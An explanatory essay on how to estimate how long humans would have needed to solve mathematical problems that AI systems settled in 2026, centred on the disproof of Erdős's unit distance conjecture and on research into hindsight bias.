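# Estimating how long humans would have needed to solve the problems AI has solved

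## What counterfactual research time means

Counterfactual research time is the time humans would have needed to solve a problem if an AI system had not solved it. Estimating it became a practical concern in 2026, when AI systems settled a series of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and one that had been open since 1859. A theorem that would have occupied a whole field for another fifty years is a more impressive result than one that some specialist would have proved by the following spring. Nobody can observe counterfactual research time, because it concerns a world in which the AI did not solve the problem.

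The numbers people usually quote measure something other than counterfactual research time. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. One of the problems, Lech's multiplicity conjecture in algebra, had been open since 1960. Those 66 years are the age of the question, not the time people spent working on it, so the two figures don't show that the machine did 66 years of work in about three hours. The age would be the same whether a hundred people had spent most of their careers on the problem or three people had looked at it for a week each.

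### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known proof or disproof, but some problems listed as open have already been solved in work that was forgotten. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes one such case, Problem 333 on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's questions. On Christmas morning 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, posted an AI proof of it. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The following month, a team led by Google DeepMind, which had run its Gemini model on 700 problems marked "open" there, reported that it had solved four and found forgotten older solutions to nine more. When a problem has already been solved, the counterfactual research time is about the time a good literature search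 would take.

Many open problems are general claims of the form "every object of this kind has that property". A proof must show by logical steps that the claim holds in every case, but a single case where it fails, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, concerned maps, built from polynomials, that send each point of a space to a point in the same space. The conjecture was that if a quantity computed from the map, its Jacobian determinant, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then no two points are sent to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a counterexample, a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. This counterexample is quick to check but took from 1939 to 2026 to find, so we can't judge how hard a counterexample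 was to find by how easy it is to check.

Until recently, other mathematicians did nearly all the checking of proofs, and a long proof could take them months. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a system the programmer Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. New proofs can draw on a shared library, Mathlib, which already holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

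Lean checks that the proof fits the statement, but people still have to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the system, gives an example in two lines of code that seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean would still accept it as a statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

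An estimate of how long people would have needed must first specify which theorem it covers, because a smaller theorem may need much less work. The Lean code that accompanies OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture proves a corollary in the paper, not the conjecture itself. For about 38 of the roughly 290 October theorems with Lean code, the code similarly does not state the paper's main theorem. There is no such doubt about the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the statement experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

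### The results that raised the question

Five announcements in 2026 did most to make people ask how long humans would have taken:

- **May:** an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI (2026) announced.
- **July:** Claude Fable, a model made by the company Anthropic, found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.
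- **August:** an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of computing in all, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes from the company.
- **October:** OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems.
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

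In September OpenAI also announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, which Scientific American covered in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The newest result, which GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), is a December 4 counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted solutions to famous problems on Wikipedia's list and found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026 by the end of November, all with AI.

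News reports tend to describe these problems by their age. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, for instance, describes AI as solving problems that "stumped human mathematicians for decades". "Stumped" suggests that mathematicians spent decades trying. That is fair for the unit distance problem, but for many problems on Bloom's site, nobody knows how long people tried. The research group Epoch AI faced this uncertainty when the first few Erdős problems were solved. Its *FrontierMath*, the announcement of a set of test problems, raises the question of how hard people had tried to solve those Erdős problems, and the group limited its own set to problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

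### Calendar delay, research effort and the time a team would need

"How long would humans have taken?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same problem.

*Calendar delay* is the number of years from the day the AI solved the problem to the day humans would otherwise have solved it. It measures how much earlier the world got the result.

*Research effort* is the number of person-years of skilled work that the human solution would have taken, including failed attempts. If nine people each spend a year on a problem and get nowhere, and a tenth solves it in a year, the effort is ten person-years, though the published proof reflects only one of them. The machine's failed attempts ought to count too. OpenAI's three hours is an average over results, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get them. Mathematicians seldom record their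 effort, especially on things that failed. A rare exception comes from Hales, who reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Even this comparison is loose, since the theorems are different and both projects translated a proof that already existed.

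The third quantity is *the time a well-chosen team would need if it started today* and worked on nothing else. Experts often have this in mind when they call a result easy or hard. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better mathematical constructions, on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known solution for 23 of them. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. He may well be right, but we still don't know whether any such expert would have done that work in this decade or the next.

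The link between the quantities is attention, the amount of serious work a problem actually receives, in person-years per year. Take a problem that needs 2 more person-years of work. Suppose it gets 0.1 person-years of attention a year, which is one mathematician giving it about five weeks out of every twelve months. Then a solution is

2 person-years ÷ 0.1 person-years per year = 20 years

away. The research effort is 2 person-years and the calendar delay is 20 years. Two good people working full time might finish in a year, if the work splits neatly between them, which in mathematics it often does not. So when an AI solves this problem in an afternoon, one person can say that it saved 20 years, another that it saved two years of work, and a third that a pair of postdocs could have done it by next winter. All three are right. The age of the problem is a further number again, and nothing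 in the calculation depends on it.

Something close to this happened with Erdős Problem 1102, a question from 1981 about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. According to Quanta, the first comment on the problem's page came in October 2025 from Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics. By early November, van Doorn had posted progress toward an answer, though not a full solution, and had convinced the mathematician Terence Tao that the argument was correct. Van Doorn did this work without AI. The problem was 44 years old, and one person made progress on it within weeks of taking an interest, which suggests that it had lacked attention.

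Of course, no problem comes with a fixed bill of 2 person-years. People try an idea, it usually fails, and they try another or give up. A better description uses the hazard rate, the chance per year that somebody solves a problem that is still unsolved. In words:

hazard rate = attention × chance of success per unit of work

If a person-year of work has about one chance in two of solving the problem, and the problem gets a tenth of a person-year annually, the hazard rate is about 5% a year. The average wait is again 20 years, but the actual wait can now vary widely. If the rate stays at 5%, there is a 40% chance that a solution comes within ten years and a 13% chance that the problem is still open after forty. Even somebody who knew the hazard rate exactly could not say when the human solution would have come, so an estimate of calendar delay should be a range.

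The formula also shows why a problem's age is poor evidence of research effort. A problem can last eighty years because almost nobody tries it, or because many people try and each has almost no chance. The hazard rate is low in both cases, but the research effort is far larger in the second. Not all effort counts equally, either. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Bloom says that most of the human work on that problem was likely spent trying to prove the conjecture. That work could not have produced a proof, because the conjecture was false.

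### Naming the baseline

An estimate such as "twenty years" is therefore incomplete without a baseline that specifies who would have worked on the problem, with what tools, and how much attention they would have given it.

The choice of people can matter more than their number. The construction that disproved the unit distance conjecture uses ideas from algebraic number theory. According to OpenAI, specialists in that field knew these ideas well, but their relevance to plane geometry came as a great surprise. A team of geometers and a team that included a number theorist might therefore have needed very different amounts of time. But choosing to include the number theorist already uses part of the answer, so a "well-chosen" team has to be one that somebody could have chosen before the solution was known.

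Deciding which tools a human baseline should allow is hard because mathematicians now use AI themselves. Understanding AI quotes a graduate student, Vasiliy Neckrasov, who once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether an unfamiliar area had anything to offer; now AI points him to the right pages. Humans with a library, humans with a chatbot that searches the literature, and humans with a chatbot that proves theorems are three different baselines. The third makes the estimate nearly meaningless. In January 2026 Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, solved Erdős Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercially available model. If the baseline includes that model, the human time for the problem is just the time two people need to prompt it. For most purposes the sensible baseline allows the tools people had before AI could do the central reasoning, though exactly where to draw that line is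 a matter of judgement.

The baseline should also leave people free to find their own proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. No group of humans was going to write that, so the baseline should be the time they would have taken to find any proof, presumably a far shorter one, if a shorter one exists.

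AI also changes how much attention people give to the problems. Bloom's website raised attention to the Erdős problems by giving scattered enthusiasts a place to meet. AI has since lowered it, at least among some of the people best placed to solve them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős problem community. The estimated calendar delay for an Erdős problem would therefore be longer if we assumed the attention level of late 2026 instead of 2024, and AI itself would have caused part of the difference.

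## How long humans would have needed for the unit distance problem

Experts left an unusually good record of what they thought people could have done without OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. When the company announced the result on May 20, 2026, nine mathematicians published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, in which they simplified the proof and each commented on it. Alon writes that the AI did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do, but Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believes that she and her co-authors could have found the counterexample themselves in about the time they spent on the AI's. Both may be right, and the details of the counterexample help explain how.

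### Erdős's grid and his conjecture

Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row form eight pairs that are exactly an inch apart. In a three-by-three grid, they form 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* points out. For large n, a row of n points gives n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of such pairs that any arrangement of n points can have.

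In 1946 Erdős improved on the plain grid by packing the points closer together, so that points one unit apart are no longer neighbours. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up lie √(a² + b²) steps apart, and some whole numbers are a sum of two squares in several ways:

1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

Counting both orders and all signs gives 32 different moves of length √1105, or about 33 steps. If we shrink the grid until √1105 steps equal one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 32 partners at distance 1, compared with four in the plain grid, where one step is one unit.

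The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of moves, but it also makes them longer, so the grid needs more points to contain them. The small primes soon run out, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points than the one before. Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant and n^x means n to the power x. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can sustain a fixed exponent above 1, even 1.000001, once n is large enough.

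Bloom reports that Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of the conjecture, and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. But he always believed that it was true, and others had reasons to agree. Nobody had beaten the grid since 1946, and OpenAI summarises some indirect evidence as well. Jiří Matoušek, and later Alon with Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, had shown that "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane obey the conjecture, in a certain sense.

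Attempts to prove the conjecture still went badly. The best upper limit on the number of pairs, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (Tao, 2026) explains one reason why nobody has improved it. If we replace the circle in the problem with a parabola, n^(4/3) is the true answer, so any better limit must use a property of circles that parabolas lack. *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Gasarch, 2026) contrasts this with a sister problem from the same 1946 paper, which asks how few different distances n points can have. Mathematicians made steady progress on that problem for decades, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved it in 2011. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, another of the nine commentators, says that their success encouraged him to think somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, and that it never occurred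 to him to try to disprove it.

### What the model built instead

We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, factor into primes much as whole numbers do, but some ordinary primes factor further, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős's many moves of equal length come from choosing one factor from each such pair.

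OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Tao gives the example of numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers. Four whole numbers specify each member, so the system has degree 4 and forms a grid in four-dimensional space. But each member is also a single complex number, and therefore a point in the plane. The set of points is the projection of a finite piece of the four-dimensional grid onto the plane.

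Tao's rough accounting shows what the degree does. Take t primes, all of size about T, in a system of degree D. If everything goes well, each prime breaks into D/2 pairs of factors, which gives Dt/2 two-way choices and so 2^(Dt/2) moves of the same length. The piece of grid that contains them has about T^(Dt/2) points. Call that number n. Then

partners per point ≈ 2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2 / log T)

and the gain in the exponent is log 2 / log T, which depends only on the size of the primes. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and added more primes, so T had to grow and the gain shrank to nothing. The model kept the primes fixed and raised the degree. T then stays where it is, and the gain stays with it.

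*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) illustrates the same trick with a simpler case. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 different sums of two members and 25 different differences. If we take all lists of d members of the set and add or subtract pairs of lists entry by entry, we get 26^d different sums and 25^d different differences. However large d is, the number of sums is the number of differences to the power 1.012, so repeating the small advantage in every dimension gives a fixed gain in the exponent.

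For unit distances, the repetition causes losses. In most systems of high degree, numbers can factor into primes in more than one way, which eliminates many of the moves. The model's proof required an infinite sequence of systems in which the loss per dimension stays bounded and the chosen primes keep breaking up. Such sequences already existed, built with a method called class field towers that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had published in 1964. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had later shown how to control the primes, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose.

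The model's proof gives no value for the gain, and the nine mathematicians' simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, one of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton, raised this to 0.014 by sharpening every step of the argument (Sawin 2026, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*). By July the record was about 0.036, according to Tao, while the upper limit remains 1/3.

### Why the people who looked did not find it

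Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, along with many mathematicians in other fields. Most of their effort probably went into trying to prove a statement that was false. But that can't fully explain why they didn't find a counterexample, because a few people did look for one, and some of them searched the richer systems, which mathematicians call number fields.

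The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer system, keep it fixed, and take more and more of its points. Sawin's comment in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever system one picks. Tao's formula shows the same thing, since D cancels out of the exponent. Somebody who tried degree 4, then 8, then 16 would have found no improvement and no reason to continue. The smaller correction terms would have given no hint either, because in every system they help at some sizes and hurt at others. The gain appears only if the degree grows without limit while the primes stay fixed, and nothing in the fixed-degree results suggests trying that.

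Computer experiments would not have helped, because the new construction overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has very roughly a hundred million digits. This estimate comes from comparing the two formulas with the best constants now known.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto came closest, as far as anyone has reported. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number fields. He kept their degree bounded, a case in which Sawin's calculation shows no gain, and then stopped. Tsimerman writes that he did think of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes up time and often fails. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region to take and how much splitting to require, without a reliable intuition for whether any combination will work.

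Tsimerman was about as well suited to this problem as a person could be. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes a career spent applying tools from one area of mathematics to another where nobody had used them. In his last few years of eligibility for the medal, he gave up fun side projects for work with a higher expected return. A long search for a counterexample that most experts thought did not exist would have looked like a poor use of his time. OpenAI's model had no competing projects. Arul Shankar, who read its edited reasoning, notes that it spent most of its effort on constructions, moved quickly through many of them, and became methodical once it reached the right idea.

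### Would Wood's team have found it?

Wood claims that if someone had assembled the nine authors' expertise a month earlier to look for a counterexample, the group would have found one in the time the authors spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But Wood also claims that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, and that the experts had no reason to agree to take part.

The first part implies surprisingly little work. Scientific American reported on May 21 that OpenAI had given the problem to its model two weeks earlier. Nine people working full time for two weeks would put in 18 person-weeks, or about four person-months. They presumably did other things too, so the real figure must be lower.

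A result from later in May offers a partial test. The sum-product conjecture, which Erdős first published in 1976, concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set. It held that a set of *n* numbers must give nearly *n*² different sums or nearly *n*² different products. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved it for real numbers in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*, but the original version, for whole numbers, remains open. Their counterexample also uses number fields of growing degree. The four authors used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were their own. Bloom says that a month earlier he had not known much algebraic number theory.

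So a small group with mixed expertise can settle a fifty-year-old conjecture of this type within days, which makes Wood's estimate of the working time believable. But the group already knew the most valuable fact, that fields of growing degree can work. They write that the AI's result inspired them to "revisit" the idea of using such fields, so the idea had apparently come up before and led nowhere. Their problem also needed much less number theory than the unit distance problem did.

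Wood's imagined team would have had two advantages of its own. It would have known to look for a counterexample, whereas OpenAI asked its model only whether Erdős was right. Choosing the team's members also depends on knowing the solution. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says OpenAI approached him because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich towers. Litt had seen the problem on Bloom's website but knew little about its history, and Wood and Shankar had never heard of it.

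Tsimerman is more doubtful that the last step was easy. He finds the construction intimidating "even if you know what is going on", and warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. His opinion deserves extra weight because he is the only contributor who reports having tried a number-field counterexample in advance.

Other AI systems have since reached the result. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes an Anthropic engineer who says that the company's Mythos model can also disprove the conjecture, and reports that the model often took a different route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many AI agents on one problem. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its base model and no internet access, it arrived at the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration. These runs support the view that the published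 literature already contained everything needed. They are weaker evidence of how long people would have needed, because the system kept its partial results and failed attempts through 15 rounds, a degree of persistence that Tsimerman, reasonably, did not put into the problem.

### Bloom's four conditions, with numbers

Bloom's comment explains the failure as a coincidence that never happened. A solution needed one good mathematician who met four conditions at once. Nobody has measured how common any of them is, so the numbers attached to them here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 2,000 mathematicians work in fields close enough to matter, and that in a given year:

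1. one in 100 of them spends significant time on the unit distance problem;
2. one in ten of those seriously tries to disprove the conjecture;
3. one in 20 of those thinks other number fields promising enough for a long exploration;
4. one in ten of those knows enough class field theory to see that existing theorems finish the job.

The number of suitable people per year is then

2,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.01

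or one per century. If such a person always succeeds, the hazard rate is about 1% a year and the average wait is 100 years.

This multiplication treats the fourth condition as if it were independent of the others, and it surely isn't. Somebody who thinks number fields are promising is likely to be a number theorist already. Somebody who wants to disprove the conjecture will naturally start from the only good construction anyone had, which is number-theoretic. On the other hand, the people who spend significant time on the problem are mostly geometers and combinatorialists, who seldom know class field theory. The wait changes enormously with such assumptions:

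| Illustrative assumption | Suitable people per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| The four chances as listed | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Half of those who explore number fields know class field theory | 0.05 | 20 years |
| The same, and one in five of those seeking a counterexample explores number fields | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Only one in 100 of those who explore number fields knows class field theory | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

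The five-year row implies a 20% chance of a solution every year. At that rate, the conjecture would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of remaining open from 1964, when Golod and Shafarevich published their method, to 2026. The row therefore makes sense only if something had recently made a solution much more likely. The thousand-year row is also doubtful, because if suitable people were that rare, it would be odd that Alexeev and Tsimerman got as close as they did. Their attempt suggests that the conditions tend to occur together.

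It also suggests a fifth factor, whether the person keeps going, which Bloom's wording includes but which is easy to leave out of the calculation. Tsimerman had the background, was looking for a counterexample and considered number fields, but he tried only briefly. If only one suitable person in four persists to the end, the 20-year wait in the table becomes 80 years.

The wait could also have been shorter, because Bloom's list describes one person finding one construction, and there was at least one easier route. After OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians using Mythos found a milder construction that builds its number systems by adding many square roots. It gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, which beats Erdős's grid but does not disprove the conjecture that the exponent tends to 1. Tao imagines someone discovering this version first and someone else then seeing that Golod–Shafarevich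 towers would strengthen it, so that no single person has to meet all four conditions. Dropping the fourth condition entirely would cut the 100-year wait to ten years. That is too large a reduction, because even the milder construction needs some algebraic number theory and the same leap to growing degree.

Deliberately assembling a team changes the estimate far more than any of this. An organiser who recruits geometers and number theorists, pays them to work on the problem and tells them to look for a counterexample ensures that the first, second and fourth conditions hold. The team must still explore growing degree and persist. If the chance of that is one in two, the conjecture has an even chance of being disproved within months. Wood would presumably put the chance higher.

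But an organiser who did not know the answer could not have made those choices so well. Suppose there was one chance in ten of telling the team to look for a counterexample, one chance in five of including the right number theorists, and an even chance of success for a team with both. Then one team in 100 would succeed. At four person-months per team, the expected effort to reach a solution would be 400 person-months, or about 33 person-years, a hundred times what Wood's team would have used.

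### Why Alon, Wood and Bloom can all be right

The same illustrative numbers show how the three judgements fit together. The calculation assumes that 20 people a year spend significant time on the problem. If each spends about five weeks, the problem receives 2 person-years of attention annually. Over the 80 years since 1946, that makes 160 person-years without a solution, which is the kind of record Alon has in mind. At the same rate, the further 100 years that Bloom's conditions might imply would add 200 person-years before someone succeeded, whereas Wood's team needs about four person-months.

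| | Calendar delay | Research effort from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians carry on as before | about 100 years | about 200 person-years |
| Someone funds teams without knowing the answer | depends on when the funding starts | about 33 person-years |
| Someone assembles Wood's team and asks for a counterexample | a few weeks | about 4 person-months |

The first and last rows describe the same theorem, but they differ by a factor of several hundred in effort and more than a thousand in time. Nearly all of the difference comes from where people direct their attention. Litt says that so few people work in his own area, arithmetic geometry, that arguably every problem there gets too little attention. Recruiting Wood's team would have meant taking several arithmetic geometers off other work.

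The first row applies to the world as it was in early 2026, although its figure of 100 years could easily be 20 or 300. Several decades seems a fair central guess for the calendar delay. The conjecture had already stood for six decades after the towers became available, and nothing suggests that opinion was turning against it. Bloom's website might have helped, since people like Litt, who knew the right number theory, saw the problem there, but Litt did not start looking for counterexamples until OpenAI asked him to check one.

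The only real disagreement is between Wood and Tsimerman, over how hard the work would have been for a team already pointed in the right direction. If Wood is too optimistic by a factor of ten, her team needs about three person-years instead of four person-months. That barely changes the calendar delay, because nobody was going to assemble the team.

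## Why the effort is hard to reconstruct once an answer is known

Wood and Tsimerman disagree about how hard the unit distance counterexample was to find, and both formed their opinions after reading it. Bloom's comment in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* shows how learning the answer can change a person's judgement. On April 16, 2026, Bloom had included the problem in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems", replying to people who thought Erdős's questions were all trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. The result in May surprised him. He was slightly less surprised when he learned it was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw it generalised Erdős's own grid.

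Some of that change is reasonable. If existing theorems were enough to settle a problem, it was easier than it looked, and an expert should lower the estimate of how long humans would have needed. But people tend to lower it too far because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable or easier to reach once one knows it.

### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that started this line of research, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Twenty students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Another twenty, whose passage included an extra sentence reporting that the British had won, gave it 57%.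 A false report had a similar effect. Students who read that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who were not told the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one students gave the reported outcome a higher chance if they had read the report, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Knowing a proof probably has a similar effect. To a reader who knows the counterexample, the Golod–Shafarevich towers are obviously the relevant part of number theory, but before May 2026 they were one of thousands of things that most geometers had never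 studied.

Fischhoff's other two experiments are closer to what mathematicians have to estimate. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still moved by 9.2 points, almost as much as in the first experiment. In the other, students who had learned an outcome guessed the answers of students who had not, and they were off by 8.7 points. An expert who estimates what colleagues would have found without the AI has much the same task.

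Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds the students gave it, with the largest effect on outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Nobody has measured this effect for open problems. If it were the same size, an expert who would have given humans a 10% chance of solving a problem within ten years (odds of 1 to 9) would give them about 18% (odds of 2 to 9) after learning that the problem had been solved. Assuming an unsolved problem is equally likely to be solved in any given year, the expert's implied average wait would fall from 95 years to 50.

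Hindsight bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, which puts the typical informed answer above about 65% of the uninformed ones. The shift was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

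Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from FORRT's project tracking replications, lists a successful attempt by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a shift of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), which may be an earlier report of the Brazilian study, since their topics are so similar.

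### Do these findings apply to proofs?

Solving anagrams resembles a number theorist's work a little more closely than guessing about an unfamiliar war does, because anagrams are hard to solve and easy to check. Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001) found that people who saw the solutions thought the anagrams were easier than people who had worked on them did. In a 1996 experiment by Kelley and Jacoby, described in Koriat and Bjork (2005), people who had just solved an anagram could predict quite well how hard others would find it, but their predictions were much less accurate when they made them with the solution in front of them.

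If the same is true of mathematics, the best judge of a theorem's difficulty is someone who proved it after a struggle. At least one such person exists when humans solve a problem, but when an AI solves it alone, everyone who understands the proof learned it by reading. Hindsight may therefore distort judgements of AI results more than judgements of human ones. Tsimerman, who warned against calling finished proofs obvious, is a partial exception because he had tried the problem himself.

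Courts face a similar problem in patent law, where they must decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person before it existed. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how people make this judgment using real patents. One patent was for a way to teach baseball pitching without individual instruction, using a ball with the finger positions marked on it. Only 24% of people who saw just the problem thought a solution would be obvious, but 76% of those who also saw the marked ball called it obvious. The gap probably overstates the bias. The first group judged whether *any* solution was obvious while the second judged a particular one, and neither group had the expertise that the law assumes.

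Mandel also found that explicit warnings about hindsight did not help, and Guilbault and colleagues found no benefit from other attempts to reduce the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might help. In mathematics, this is a reason to rely on documents written before the solution, such as Bloom's April list, rather than on an expert's promise to be careful. The bias may well halve some experts' estimates of calendar delay, but no experiment justifies a specific correction.

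### Short proofs can take a long search

A two-page proof looks like a few days' work. In his comment on the unit distance problem, Litt names two well-known conjectures with short, clever proofs, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. The first was open for nine years and the second for 27.

The Kakeya problem asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. In the finite field version, which Thomas Wolff posed in 1999, coordinates wrap around like the hours on a clock. With five values per coordinate, three-dimensional space has 125 points and each line has five. Wolff asked whether such a set must always fill at least a fixed fraction of the space, however many values the coordinates can take. Tao and other strong mathematicians obtained partial results with complicated methods before Zeev Dvir, a computer scientist, proved it in 2008. After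 a small improvement by Alon and Tao, the argument for the 125-point space goes like this:

1. A polynomial of degree at most 4 in three variables has 35 coefficients. If the set had only 34 points, we could choose the coefficients, not all zero, so that the polynomial equals zero at every point of the set, because 34 equations of this kind can't force 35 unknowns to be zero.
2. The set contains a full line in every direction. Along each of these lines the polynomial has five zeros but degree at most 4, so it must be zero as a polynomial on that line.
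3. The highest-degree part of the polynomial is therefore zero in every direction, and hence at all 125 points. No nonzero polynomial of such low degree can do that, so the set must have at least 35 points.

With more values per coordinate, the same steps show that the set always fills more than a sixth of three-dimensional space. A good undergraduate can follow this in an afternoon.

The sensitivity conjecture, which Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy posed in 1992, concerns functions that turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or a no. It says that two measures of how easily changes to the string can flip the answer are never very far apart. Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial soon showed that it would follow from a statement about *n*-dimensional cubes, which have 2ⁿ corners, each with *n* neighbours. The statement is that if we choose more than half of the corners, some chosen corner must have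 at least √*n* chosen neighbours.

Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it must. He wrote the cube's edges as a table of numbers and gave each edge a plus or minus sign so that the table multiplied by itself equals *n* times the identity matrix. Half of the table's eigenvalues are then √*n* and the other half −√*n*. By a standard theorem, the part of the table that belongs to the chosen corners still has an eigenvalue of at least √*n*, and no eigenvalue of that part can exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has. The core of the proof takes about two pages. Huang has said he first heard of the cube question in 2012 and kept returning to it until he solved it.

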